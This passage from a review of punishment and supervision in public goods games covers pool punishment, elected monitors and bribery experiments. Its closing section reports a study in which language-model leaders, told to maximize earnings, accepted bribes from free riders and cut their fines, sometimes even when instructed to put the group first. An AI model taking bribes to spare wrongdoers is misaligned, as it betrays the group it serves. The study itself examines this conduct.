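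Self-interested software agents would have no such family ties, but they could still follow a rule of this kind if they could make believable commitments about when they would punish.

### Defectors who expose freeloaders

Sasaki and Uchida (2025), in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*, instead use a model in which second-order free riders lose their good reputation. In their helping game, a donor can pay a cost $c$ to give another player a larger benefit $b$. Some players always help, some never do, and some follow a strategy with three rules. Players with this strategy help someone after receiving help. Otherwise, they help people with a good reputation and pay to punish people with a bad one. Only players who follow all three rules keep a good reputation.

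The second-order free rider in this model is a player who helps everyone. When defectors are present, this player helps them too, loses its own good reputation and becomes a target for punishment. When there are no defectors, players who always help look exactly like players who follow the three rules and can gradually replace them, after which defectors can invade. Sasaki and Uchida therefore describe defectors as a shield for the punishers, and the stable outcome is a mixture of defectors and punishers.

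Without punishment, the share of the population that follows the rules settles at $(b-2c)/(b-c)$, or two thirds if the benefit is four times the cost. Punishment raises this share. It also raises average earnings if helping creates enough benefit and each unit spent on punishment takes enough from its target. Raising average earnings is harder than deterring defection, because the gains from added cooperation have to exceed what punishers spend plus what defectors lose.

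Following complicated rules may also slightly reduce an agent's payoff, because it takes attention and memory. Sasaki and Uchida found that this loss destroys cooperation when people help and punish only according to reputation, but that cooperation can survive when they also pass on the help they have received.

The three-rule strategy cannot invade a population made up almost entirely of defectors because it must first exceed a minimum share. Like Boyd and Richerson's moralists, it can therefore maintain cooperation more easily than start it. Sasaki and Uchida also assume an infinite population in which people meet at random, all reputations are public, and nobody makes mistakes. Each encounter involves two people, and they have yet to extend the model to public goods games.

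### Whether people copy punishers

Most of these models assume that successful strategies spread by imitation or inheritance, but punishment that deters a calculating player may not deter an imitator. If one contributor in the running example spends 4 tokens to take 12 from a free rider, the free rider ends the round with 32 tokens, the punisher with 20 and the other two contributors with 24 each. A calculating player gains nothing by free riding, because contributing would also have earned 32. But a player who copies the highest earner in the group will copy the free rider, and one who copies the highest-earning contributor will copy someone who did not punish.

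An imitator will see free riding as unsuccessful only if the penalty exceeds 20 tokens, rather than 12. Punishing looks unsuccessful however large the penalty is, because a contributor who leaves it to others always earns more in that round. Punishment can spread by imitation only if people also copy members of more successful groups, follow the majority, or judge success over a long period.

In an experiment in Lausanne with 436 participants new to punishment experiments, social learning disfavoured altruistic punishment, as the calculation predicts when people can learn from each other's earnings. This result counts against the idea that altruistic punishment spreads simply because people learn from one another, which several explanations of human cooperation depend on.

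Other evidence suggests that punishment can spread when people pass on advice. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Baum and Richerson (2025) had successive groups, or generations, of ten undergraduates play ten rounds of a public goods game. Players could write messages to each other and punish defectors in every round, and punishment became more effective as more players joined in, much as in the coordinated-punishment model. In one experiment, each generation received written advice from the one before it. In another, some players returned to join the next group. Baum and Richerson also varied the cost of punishing between series of groups. Coordinated punishment evolved over the generations.

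Players can learn why punishing is worthwhile from advice, but not from a list of earnings alone. Messages also let players act together, which removes much of the risk of paying alone. The experiment is therefore better evidence for coordinated punishment than for the idea that people will copy a lone punisher who has just lost money.

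## Central authorities and shared punishment funds

When players punish individually, each has a reason to leave the cost to others. A group can try to avoid this through pool punishment, in which players pay into a common fund before they know who will contribute to the public good. The fund then fines free riders, much as a tax-funded police force would.

*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) compares peer punishment with a tax-funded pool in groups of five. A peer punisher paid 50 cents for each person punished and took one euro from that person. A taxpayer paid 50 cents once, and every free rider then lost one euro for each taxpayer. Punishing two free riders therefore cost a peer punisher one euro, compared with 50 cents for a taxpayer. With one free rider the costs were equal, and with none only the taxpayer paid. At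 these prices, a fund saves its contributors money only when the group has at least two free riders, so a fund that makes free riding rare usually loses this advantage.

When players pay into a punishment fund in advance, everyone can also see in each round who has not paid. Under peer punishment, if everyone contributes to the public good, players who would punish free riders look the same as those who never would, because there is no one to punish.

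Toshio Yamagishi's 1986 experiment with fines on the lowest contributor, described earlier, used a fund of this kind and was the first to test punishment in a public goods game. Players decided how much to pay towards sanctions before contributing to the pot. A fund is also open to second-order free riding, because a self-interested player contributes to the pot to avoid the fine but leaves others to pay into the fund. Yamagishi's title, *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good*, refers to this problem.

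### Fining people who do not pay

In *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011) worked out when a fund can survive among such players. Their model resembles Hauert's, with random groups of five, a multiplier of 3 and a payoff of 1 for staying out, but each contribution of 1 benefits only the other four players. Pool punishers contribute and also pay 0.7 into a fund, and each defector loses 0.7 for every pool punisher in the group. Peer punishers instead pay 0.7 after the game to take 0.7 from each defector.

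If everyone contributes and pays into the fund, each player earns 2 from the game and keeps 1.3 after the fee. A player who contributes but skips the fee keeps the full 2, so others copy that player until no one pays into the fund. Defectors then take over, and the cycle from Hauert's model begins again. Pool punishers make up the population only a seventh of the time.

If the fund fines non-payers as if they were defectors, no other strategy can replace pool punishers once they have taken over. Skipping the fee still saves 0.7, but a non-payer among four payers is now fined 2.8.

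| Share of time the population consists of punishers | Non-payers not fined | Non-payers fined |
|---|---|---|
| Pool punishment only | 14% | 100% |
| Peer punishment only | 94% | 94% |
| Both available: pool punishers | 0.3% | 100% |
| Both available: peer punishers | 95% | 0% |

These figures are for a limiting case in which players always copy higher earners and almost never experiment, but simulations gave similar results over a wide range of settings.

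Fining non-punishers usually raises the question of who pays for those fines. Sigmund points out in *Punish or perish* that people who skip this duty can spread unnoticed because few offenders are left to reveal them. A fund avoids the problem because a single payment covers every level of enforcement. Extra fines may make the fund more expensive, but the result holds as long as a payer earns more than someone who stays out, which in this example requires a fee below 1.

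Fining non-punishers does not help peer punishers, because they can identify a non-punisher only when a defector is present. In the limiting case, the population never contains more than two strategies at once, so punishers, defectors and non-punishing contributors are never all present together.

Sigmund and colleagues summarize the result as "Efficiency is traded for stability." Members of a population of pool punishers earn 1.3 each, 35 percent less than the 2 earned by peer punishers who have nobody to punish. Players who stay out earn 1, so the fee takes 70 percent of what players would gain by cooperating without a fund.

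In return, pool punishment survived far higher rates of random choice by players. Cooperation among peer punishers broke down when players chose at random about once in every hundred updates, and most players then stayed out of the game. As in Hauert's model, however, neither system emerged when participation was compulsory. Sigmund and colleagues also assumed that the fund works, without specifying how a group would set one up or who would supervise it.

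Pool punishment also requires fining non-payers in structured populations, where players do not mix randomly. *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff* cites simulations by Perc in which pool punishment lasted in such populations only if non-payers were sanctioned heavily enough.

### The same choice with real players

Traulsen and colleagues tested these predictions with 100 participants in 20 groups. After two practice games, each group played 25 rounds. In each round, players could stay out and receive 40 cents, or join and contribute either 50 cents or nothing. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 3.1 and shared it among those who had joined. Each player earned 1.05 euros if all five contributed and nobody punished, or 55 cents if all five also paid the tax. Only free riders could be fined in the first ten rounds. After that, players who contributed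 without punishing faced the same fine.

In the six groups that had only pool punishment, few players paid the tax at first, but most did once non-payers faced fines. Contributions rose and defection fell, but earnings dropped by about a third. The highest average earnings in the experiment were 79 cents a round, while groups with an enforced tax earned about 51 cents.

Eight other groups could use both kinds of punishment. After the fines on non-payers began, most players paid the tax in 87.5 percent of the last ten rounds, and in no round did three players punish individually, as the model predicts. The earlier rounds fitted the model less well. It predicts that peer punishers should win when non-payers go free, but players used the fund slightly more than peer punishment. In the six groups with only peer punishment, a majority punished in 27 percent of the last ten rounds, probably because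 there was hardly anyone to punish.

The title's claim that people "prefer" pool punishment is generous. A player who expected the other four to pay could save 50 cents by refusing the tax, but would be fined 4 euros. The experimenters, rather than the players, introduced this fine. Traulsen and colleagues describe the taxpayers as trapping one another, and note that the groups would have earned more by abandoning the fund for peer punishment. In a later experiment, participants could choose between an authority that fined non-payers and one that did not. They were biased against the one that did, even though this lowered their earnings. People may therefore reject fines on non-payers, which a fund needs to survive.

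### Joining a group that punishes

People can also come under a system of penalties by moving to a group that has one. Gürerk (2007), in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*, describes an experiment with Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, first published in 2006, in which 84 participants played in seven sets of twelve. At the start of each of 30 rounds, every player chose between a community where members could only contribute and one where they could also spend tokens to reward one another, or to take three tokens from another member for each one spent. Because individual members did the punishing, the experiment tests whether people will accept penalties, not whether they will accept a central authority.

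At first, only 37 percent of participants chose the community with sanctions, and joining it looked like a bad decision. Its members contributed more than those in the other community (12.7 tokens against 7.3), but they earned less (38.1 against 44.4) because they punished so heavily. Free riders earned 30.2 tokens there, compared with 49.7 in the other community.

A minority of participants, between 13 and 16 percent, drove the shift to the sanctioning community by contributing a lot and paying to punish those who did not. From the fifth round, high contributors there earned more than free riders in the community without sanctions, and participants began to switch. More than a quarter of those who switched went from contributing nothing to contributing everything. In the last round, 93 percent of participants were in the sanctioning community and gave an average of 19.4 of their 20 tokens,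 while the few left in the other community gave nothing.

Most newcomers also began punishing immediately, although a selfish player would have contributed and left the punishing to others. Gürerk attributes this to conformity, which fits Henrich and Boyd's argument about copying the majority. Punishing also cost little by the end, when contributors who punished earned under 2 percent less than those who did not.

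In 2023, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment exactly with 1,008 people in seven European countries. Five of the seven laboratories met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford only 64 percent ended up in the sanctioning community, and in both Oxford and Warsaw its members did not earn significantly more than non-members. In Valencia 92 percent joined, but they contributed only 10.7 tokens. The early reluctance to join did not replicate, as more than half of the participants in every laboratory chose the sanctioning community in the first round.

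The advantage is therefore robust in Europe, though its size varies by place. The replications all used the same prices for punishment, so they cannot show how expensive it can become before people stop moving. They also did not include cities such as Muscat and Athens, where antisocial punishment was common.

Information can reduce the early losses. When Gürerk told new participants how previous groups had fared, more of them joined the punishing community from the start. They punished less and reached full cooperation sooner.

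### Setting up an institution

Moving to a community that already has penalties is easier than creating one. Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl studied how institutions form in a 2009 paper. The running example shows why forming one is difficult. Suppose players can found an institution that makes its members contribute all 20 tokens but has no power over anyone who stays out. Two members would earn 16 each, less than the 20 they would have without it. Three would earn 24 each, while the outsider would earn 44. Four would earn 32 each.

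If three players are going to found the institution anyway, the fourth does better to stay out. If the three refuse to proceed without the fourth, the fourth will join, because each player earns 32 tokens with all four as members and 20 with no institution. But this threat is hard to believe, because the three would earn more by going ahead alone than by giving up. A running cost can make it credible. If membership costs 5 tokens a round, three members earn only 19 each and have no reason to proceed, while four members earn 27 each. Each player then knows that the institution depends on them. Part of the cost that makes a fund inefficient can therefore help get everyone to join.

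Groups can also vote on the kind of sanctions they will face. Lo Iacono and colleagues report that this can increase cooperation, citing experiments by Matthias Sutter and colleagues and by Markussen, Putterman and Tyran. Similarly, Tyran and Feld found that a weak fine works much better when players have chosen it.

Groups that most need rules may fail to establish effective ones by vote. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling (2012) had people play a public goods game, then sorted them into cooperative and uncooperative groups. Each group received an institution with rules, monitoring, rewards and punishments. When punishments were high and players could not change the rules, both kinds of group generally obeyed demands for high contributions. When players voted on how the institution developed, the uncooperative groups did not achieve high cooperation. Voluntary institutions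 may therefore succeed partly because of the people who choose them.

Some groups divide the work of punishing without any formal decision. In Ramalingam, Godoy and colleagues (2014), *An individualistic approach to institution formation in public good games*, each player decided alone whether to have the right to punish, and these separate choices were enough to raise cooperation. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016), in *Building the Leviathan*, let players hand their power to punish to someone else. Peer punishment failed to overcome free riding in this experiment, but groups sustained cooperation when they could transfer the power. Cooperators who did not want to punish gave it to those who did, so second-order free riders supported the punishers without punishing anyone themselves.

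Players may agree on a punisher even without a transfer. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, found that groups tacitly left punishment to their strongest member, who sometimes lost money by punishing.

### Elected and randomly chosen monitors

Baldassarri and Grossman (2011), in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, studied whether the way a punisher is chosen affects cooperation. They ran a public goods game with 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives, in which a single monitor had the power to punish. Some groups had a randomly chosen monitor, and others elected one by secret ballot. Contributions rose under a random monitor and rose further under an elected one, although both had the same powers.

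Baldassarri and Grossman attribute the difference to legitimacy, but an election also changes who holds the job. F1000's *Legitimate authority?* notes that the elected monitors were disproportionately male, locally born, better educated and richer, so farmers may have responded to these people's existing standing as well as to the vote. Grossman and Baldassarri's *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* also reports higher contributions under elected leaders than under leaders picked by lottery, but it uses almost the same sample, so it is not an independent confirmation.

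The participants were members of real cooperatives and probably knew one another, which makes the result more relevant to everyday institutions than most laboratory findings. It is less informative about purely selfish players, who should respond identically to two monitors that punish in the same way.

### One authority against many punishers

A single punisher avoids duplicated penalties. If all three contributors in the running example independently take 12 tokens from a free rider, they spend and destroy three times as much as necessary. *Constraining Free Riding in Public Goods Games* reports an experiment in which a single designated punisher raised cooperation as much as letting everyone punish, and groups with a single punisher earned more.

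Centralization also prevents retaliation if only the authority can punish, and it gives the group one standard for what counts as free riding. As Fischer and colleagues note, peer punishers may disagree about how much each person should give.

The disadvantage is that the group depends on one observer. Three independent observers wrongly accuse more contributors than one does, as shown earlier, but they also miss fewer free riders. Suppose each observer catches half of all free riders, and the group imposes one fine whenever any of the three reports someone:

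| | One observer | Three observers |
|---|---|---|
| Free riders caught | 50% | 87.5% |
| Contributors wrongly fined | 10% | 27% |
| Fine needed | 30 | 19.9 |
| Average loss to a contributor from mistaken fines | 3.0 | 5.4 |

When nobody contributes, each player has only 20 tokens, enough to pay the lower fine but not the higher one. Three observers could therefore start cooperation where one could not. Once the group is cooperating, a single observer is better because contributors lose less to mistakes.

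The experimental evidence is also mixed. Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2015), in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, let players move between institutions and varied how well they could see one another's contributions. Their theory predicted that players would choose centralized sanctioning unless observation was very poor. In the experiment, the success of centralized sanctioning depended on how observability interacted with players' wish to avoid antisocial punishment. *Strike one hundred to educate one* cites a meta-analysis in which decentralized punishment was more effective than centralized punishment, but adds that an elected authority can outperform peer punishment.

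Giving one person more power than a monitor has can work very well. In Hamman, Weber and Woon's *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, groups elected a delegate and provided the public good in full. Voters chose cooperative delegates and replaced those who did not bring about full contributions. In some groups, however, a bare majority used the delegate to exploit everyone else's contributions.

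The payoffs show when this is tempting. Suppose five players have 20 tokens each, the multiplier is 1.6, and a majority of three makes only the other two contribute. The pot of 40 grows to 64 and pays everyone 12.8. The three end with 32.8 tokens each, slightly more than the 32 they would earn if all five contributed, and the other two end with 12.8. In general, a coalition of $k$ players gains from exploiting the rest when

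$$k<\frac{n}{r}$$

With four players, a majority of three would earn only 28 each by exploiting the fourth, which is less than they would earn under full cooperation. A higher multiplier gives the majority a stronger interest in everyone's contribution, and at a multiplier of 2 or more, exploitation never pays. Below 2, elections alone may not protect the minority, because the delegate who exploits them has the votes of everyone who profits.

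## Supervisors who take bribes or profit from fines

A supervisor who takes bribes needs only one willing free rider, whereas an elected delegate who exploits a minority needs the support of everyone who profits. The rest of the group may never find out about the bribe. Enforcement can also go wrong without bribes if the supervisor earns money from fines.

### What a bribe is worth

Suppose one of the four players in the running example is the supervisor, who can make the others contribute by threatening a fine. Contributing 20 tokens leaves a player 12 worse off than withholding them, and raises the supervisor's share of the pot by 8. The player would therefore pay up to 12 tokens for permission to withhold, and the supervisor would accept anything above 8. If they agree on 10, they each gain 2 tokens and the other two players lose 8 each.

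Such a bargain exists whenever the gain from withholding, $e(1-r/n)$, exceeds the supervisor's share of the contribution, $er/n$, which happens when the MPCR is below 0.5.

A higher MPCR rules out this bargain but not extortion. A token in the pot is worth $r/n$ to the supervisor, while a token handed over directly is worth 1. At any MPCR below 1, a supervisor who can fine anyone for any reason therefore earns more by demanding payments than contributions. In the running example, the supervisor gets 24 tokens when three players contribute, but could collect up to 60 by threatening to take everything they have.

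A supervisor who keeps the fines faces a similar conflict. With certain detection, a fine of 13 stops free riding, so the supervisor collects no fines and gets 24 tokens from the others' contributions. A fine of 11 deters no one and brings in 33, so the supervisor does best by setting the fine slightly too low to stop free riding.

### Referees who copy each other

In these examples, the supervisor's character is fixed in advance. In *Supervised cooperation on interdependent public goods games*, Ling, Li and colleagues (2024) instead let honesty and corruption spread among referees the same way contributing and free riding spread among players.

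Their 2,500 players occupy a square grid. Each takes part in five games, one centred on the player and one on each of four neighbours, so every game has five members. A second grid of the same size holds the referees, and each referee watches the game centred on the player in the matching position. In each game, a player contributes either 1 or nothing. Player $i$ earns the following in the game centred on player $j$:

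$$P_{i,j}=R_j-x_i-(1-x_i)\left[\,y_j\,\alpha R_j+(1-y_j)\,\beta\,\right]$$

Here $R_j$ is an equal share of the multiplied pot, $x_i$ is 1 for a contributor and 0 for a defector, and $y_j$ is 1 if the referee is fair and 0 if corrupt. A fair referee takes a fraction $\alpha$ of each defector's share. A corrupt one takes a fixed bribe $\beta$ from each defector and imposes no fine.

A fair referee earns a fixed fee $m$, and a corrupt one earns $\beta$ times the number of defectors in the group. A corrupt referee therefore earns more than a fair one only when the number of defectors exceeds $m/\beta$. At $m=0.5$ and $\beta=0.2$, this takes at least three defectors in a group of five, since a corrupt referee earns 0.4 when two players defect and 0.6 when three do. If the fee is above $5\beta$, a fair referee earns more even when all five defect.

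In each round, every player compares earnings with a randomly chosen neighbour and may copy that neighbour's strategy. Referees do the same with neighbouring referees. The probability that $i$ copies $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{(P_i-P_j)/\kappa}}$$

where $\kappa$, set to 0.1, measures how often individuals choose badly. A fair referee earning 0.5 copies a corrupt neighbour who earns 0.6 with a probability of 73 percent. If the neighbour earns only 0.4, the probability is 27 percent.

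Without referees, cooperation appears on this grid only when the multiplier exceeds about 3.744. Referees lower that threshold considerably, even though some of them are corrupt:

| Fair referee's fine, as a share of pot income ($\alpha$) | Bribe ($\beta$) | Multiplier at which cooperation appears |
|---|---|---|
| No referees | None | 3.744 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
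| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.2 |

At $\alpha=0.5$, raising the multiplier from 2.4 to 2.6 takes the population from no cooperation to full cooperation. In snapshots of the grids, which start from a random mixture, defectors and corrupt referees spread at first. Some clusters of contributors survive, and corrupt referees there collect few bribes, so they earn less than their fair neighbours and start copying them. The fair referees then protect the contributors, and clusters of both grow together.

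#### Why a forced bribe works like a fine

Larger bribes help cooperation because only defectors pay them. Withholding gains a player $1-r/5$ in each game, so under a corrupt referee contributing is at least as good when

$$\beta \ge 1-\frac{r}{5}$$

A bribe deters withholding under the same condition as a fine. At a multiplier of 2.5, a bribe of 0.5 cancels the gain from withholding a contribution, whatever the other players do. With a smaller bribe, some of that gain remains, and cooperation also depends on contributors being near one another.

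A corrupt referee can take more from a defector than a fair one does. A fair referee fines a defector a fraction of their income from the pot, which is zero when everybody defects, but a corrupt referee still collects a bribe of 0.2. At $\alpha=0.05$ and a multiplier of 3, the largest possible fine is 0.12, when the other four players all contribute. No defector would willingly pay 0.2 to avoid that fine, but the model does not let defectors refuse.

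If free riders could refuse to pay the bribe, it would have to be lower than the fine, and a corrupt referee would deter free riding less than a fair one. Corrupt referees might still be better than none, because even a bribe lower than the fine makes free riding less profitable. Z. Shi and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion with another two-layer model. According to Ling and colleagues, they found that referees always improved social efficiency, even when the whole system was corrupt. Ling and colleagues wanted to account for the referees' own earnings, which such models had largely neglected.

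The size of the fee strongly affects whether referees are honest, but a high fee doesn't guarantee cooperation. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1 and a multiplier of 2.5, all referees end up corrupt when the fee is 0.3 and fair when it is 0.7, because five bribes bring in only 0.5. At the higher fee, everyone still defects, so there is no pot income to fine. At the lower fee, some cooperation survives under entirely corrupt referees once the bribe exceeds 0.3.

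The fee also comes from outside the game. Full cooperation at a multiplier of 2.7 earns each player 8.5 a round, so players could afford a fee of 0.5 each, about 6 percent of their earnings. However, paying the fee is itself a public good, and a population of defectors has no income to pay it from. Each referee also watches only one group. A referee who watched ten groups could collect ten times as many bribes, so the fee would have to grow with the number of groups.

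The most important restriction is that corrupt referees never threaten contributors. They also face no risk of discovery, and a fair referee earns the fee without any effort. Ling and colleagues note that real supervisors and players may have different networks of contacts, and *Public goods game with umpire supervision* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) builds a two-layer model on a more irregular network. Experiments with people show what happens when referees can extort money from those who have done nothing wrong, which changing the network does not.

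### Bribery games with people

*Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) describes a 2017 experiment by Muthukrishna, Patrick Francois, Shayan Pourahmadi and Joseph Henrich, in which 274 participants in Canada played in groups of four to seven. Each round, every player received 10 points and the computer picked a new leader at random, so no leader could build a reputation. The leader received a budget from fixed taxes to spend on punishment.

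In the bribery game, players could also offer points to the leader. For each player, the leader chose to punish, accept the offer or do nothing, so a player whose bribe was accepted went unpunished.

Contributions fell by 25 percent when bribery was possible. The researchers also varied the MPCR (0.3 or 0.6) and the leader's power, with each point spent on punishment taking either one or three points from the target. Stronger leaders had about twice the odds of accepting a bribe. When the MPCR was 0.3, they raised contributions if bribery was impossible and lowered them if it was possible, which is consistent with extortion. Leaders who had grown up in more corrupt countries accepted bribes more often, but those who only had family origins in such countries accepted fewer.

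#### When transparency helps

The researchers then tried two kinds of disclosure. Partial transparency showed everyone what the leader had contributed. Full transparency also showed each player's contribution and bribe, without names, and what the leader had done in response. The effects on contributions, in standard deviations, depended on the setting:

| | Effect of allowing bribery | Change from partial transparency | Change from full transparency |
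|---|---|---|---|
| Low return, weak leader | −0.21 | −0.10 | about 0 |
| Low return, strong leader | −0.53 | about 0 | +0.47 |
| High return, weak leader | −0.39 | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| High return, strong leader | −0.57 | +0.13 | +0.32 |

Full transparency recovered most of the loss under strong leaders in the low-return game, and more than half of it in both high-return games. Where leaders were weak and returns low, full transparency had no effect and partial transparency increased the loss. Muthukrishna argues that people learn from disclosure what others do, not what they should do. If most people are paying bribes and the leader contributes little, people see from the published record that contributing is foolish. This fits the earlier evidence on conditional cooperators.

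The same pattern appeared when the experimenters made leaders contribute everything, imitating Singapore's practice of tying ministers' pay to national income. This requirement could also backfire under weak leaders in the low-return game, perhaps because they took bribes to recover what they had contributed. The researchers find this part of the experiment hard to interpret.

*Transparency reduces bribery by shaping beliefs in a public goods experiment*, by Corrado, Corrado and Marazzi, found that players offered more bribes when they had no shared information about corruption. The official in the game was a computer, so the result is evidence about how disclosure changes what citizens believe and offer, but not about whether it restrains officials from taking bribes.

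#### Limiting what the supervisor can take

Freidin, Schmelz and Fischbacher (2023), in *Cooperation, Bribery, and the Rule of Law*, asked whether limits on punishment could protect cooperation even if bribery continued. Their 244 students in Bahía Blanca, Argentina, played 20 rounds in groups of three citizens and one official. In each round, every citizen had 20 points to contribute or keep, and later 5 more that they could offer as a bribe. An official who accepted a citizen's bribe could not fine that citizen in that round.

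The official received 0.13 points for every point contributed. Full cooperation by all three citizens was therefore worth 7.8 points to the official, and three bribes were worth 15. Fining a citizen cost the official 2 points, regardless of the size of the fine.

In some groups, the official could take everything a citizen had earned. In others, the fine could not exceed the points the citizen had withheld, so a citizen who contributed everything could not be fined. Allowing either bribery or uncapped fines alone left contributions about the same as in the game with neither, but allowing both lowered them by about 4 points, or almost 40 percent.

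The treatment of high contributors explains much of the difference. When fines had no cap, citizens who gave at least the group average but offered no bribe lost about 4.5 points to fines, and offering a bribe eliminated almost all of that loss. After a fine, these high contributors were more likely to offer a bribe in the next round but barely raised their contributions. High contributors protected by the cap responded by contributing more. Some officials may have fined people only to get even higher contributions, but citizens behaved as if officials wanted bribes.

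The cap did not eliminate bribery by free riders. A citizen gained 12.2 points by withholding all 20, so a 5-point bribe that guaranteed immunity was still profitable. Citizens in these groups either contributed little and bribed the official or contributed a lot and paid no bribe, and the two types roughly offset each other. This balance may not be stable, since contributions fell by 0.15 to 0.19 points a round in both bribery treatments but did not decline significantly in the other two.

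A cap of this kind weakens deterrence only slightly. A citizen gains 0.61 for each point withheld, so a fine of one point for each is enough if the official imposes it at least 61 percent of the time. The cap also makes abuse easy to prove, because anyone with the contribution record can check whether a fine was too large. Where detection is less reliable, the supervisor needs fines larger than the amount withheld, so the cap would have to be higher.

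### Punishers who profit

A supervisor who takes no bribes may still profit from punishing, for example through a bonus for each fine. If the bonus does not depend on guilt, a self-interested supervisor fines everybody. The detection probability $q$ and the false positive rate $f$ are then both 1, so the fine gives nobody a reason to contribute.

Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, tested what happens when people know that a punisher earns a bonus for punishing. Their game was simpler than the public goods game. One person receives 20 dollars and either keeps it all or gives half to a second person. A third person can then remove 5 or 10 dollars from the first.

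In a one-shot experiment with 950 participants, about 58 percent shared the money when there was no punisher, 59 percent when there was an unpaid one and 49 percent when the punisher received a bonus. An unpaid punisher did not noticeably increase sharing, and paying the punisher reduced it.

A second experiment recorded what punishers did over several rounds. With a bonus of 5 cents, they punished 72 percent of selfish choices and 23 percent of equal splits, compared with 51 and 8 percent without it. The gap between the two rates, which determines the incentive to share, widened slightly from 43 to 49 percentage points. Sharing still fell, which the change in incentives cannot explain. It fell in the first round with paid punishers, before the participants had any experience of them.

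Alam and Rai argue that paying punishers a bonus makes the meaning of punishment unclear. Targets cannot tell whether the punisher disapproves of selfishness or wants the money, so they cannot be sure that behaving fairly will protect them from punishment or is even expected. When people imagined playing with a paid punisher, 72 percent thought the game was about maximizing earnings, compared with 53 percent for an unpaid one.

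In another experiment, the researchers secretly programmed the punisher to fine every selfish choice and no fair ones. Sharing rose over eight rounds, but the gap between paid and unpaid punishers remained. This is limited evidence that experience cannot repair the damage, because the 10-dollar fine exactly equalled the gain from keeping the money. Selfish participants earned 10 dollars either way, so experience gave them no financial reason to share.

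A change in the rules did close the gap. When Alam and Rai told participants that punishers could act only against those who kept everything, sharing increased with both kinds of punisher, but more with paid ones. The Argentine experiment supports a similar remedy, though Freidin and colleagues limited the size of the fine rather than who could be fined.

People did not foresee the problem. Of 399 participants who would receive whatever the first player shared, 42.5 percent chose a paid punisher, 24.5 percent an unpaid one and 33 percent none. Those who chose a paid punisher mostly wanted the more severe penalty, which gave the lowest expected earnings, almost 20 percent less than with no punisher. A group that designs its own enforcement might therefore choose badly.

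All participants came from the United States, and Alam and Rai repeated only the basic result in a public goods game. Their explanation also relies on how people interpret motives. A purely self-interested player would care only about the chances of being fined, so a small bonus could do either harm or good.

### Language models as leaders

Baltaji and Varshney ran 4,320 games in which language models controlled every player, including the leader. Each game had five players, all controlled by the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna or Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers instructed every player to maximize its own earnings. Games lasted 15 rounds, and each player had 10 points per round. One player was the leader throughout and had a budget for fines that renewed every round.

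Unlike Muthukrishna's leaders, these leaders could accept a payment and still fine the payer, so any leniency was their choice. Some received no further instructions, some were also responsible for the group's total earnings, and some had to put the group first if the two goals conflicted.

GPT-5.6 Luna leaders were much more lenient towards free riders who offered them money. Without public disclosure, the average fine on free riders changed as follows:

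| Leader's instructions | No offer | Offer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own earnings only | 7.7 | 1.8 | 77% |
| Own and group earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 | 81% |
| Group earnings first | 2.3 | 0.7 | 70% |

Withholding all 10 points gained a player 7, 5 or 3 points at MPCRs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. An average fine of 7.7 exceeds all of these gains. A fine of 1.8 plus a one-point bribe comes to 2.8, so on these averages, a free rider who paid the bribe could expect to profit at every MPCR.

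Players whose bribes had protected them from a fine kept bribing and withholding contributions in 75 to 83 percent of cases. When the leader refused a bribe, players raised their contributions in the next round by 1.2 to 2.9 points. But leaders often accepted bribes, even when instructed to put the group first.

Claude Haiku 5.5 players hardly ever offered payments, and most leaders imposed heavier fines on those who did. When payments became possible, leaders with no instructions about the group raised their average fines by 26 percent without disclosure and 35 percent with it, although there was almost no bribery to punish. Contributions fell at the same time, and group earnings dropped by 11.5 percent without disclosure and 6.6 percent with it.

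#### One free rider who always pays

In a third set of games, a scripted player never contributed and always offered the leader one point. The resulting loss can be measured by group earnings per round, which would be 50 if nobody contributed and 125, averaged over the three values of the MPCR, if everyone contributed everything and nobody was fined.

| Model and leader's instructions | No payments, private | Payments, private | Payments, disclosed | Paying free rider, private | Paying free rider, disclosed |
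|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, own earnings | 92.5 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, own and group | 84.8 | 79.7 | 78.5 | 66.7 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, group first | 97.2 | 91.8 | 90.0 | 74.7 | 72.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, own earnings | 83.3 | 73.7 | 76.5 | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, own and group | 75.1 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 60.2 | 56.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, group first | 65.6 | 63.2 | 69.0 | 61.5 | 56.2 |

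Under disclosure, everyone saw past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's responses and the fines. When ordinary players could make payments, disclosure changed earnings significantly in only two of six cases, lowering them by 7 percent in one and raising them by 9 percent in the other. With the scripted free rider present, earnings were lower under disclosure in all six cases, significantly in five.

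Baltaji and Varshney estimated how much of the loss came from the scripted player's missing contribution by setting one member's contribution to zero and holding everything else fixed. For GPT-5.6 Luna leaders who looked after their own earnings, the free rider cut group earnings by 14.8 percent without disclosure, 2.3 percentage points more than the estimate. With disclosure, the cut was 22 percent, 12.1 percentage points more than the corresponding estimate. Members' average contributions stayed at 6.3 points without disclosure but fell from 4.9 to 3.2 with it. Players who could see a free rider pay and escape punishment evidently followed the example.

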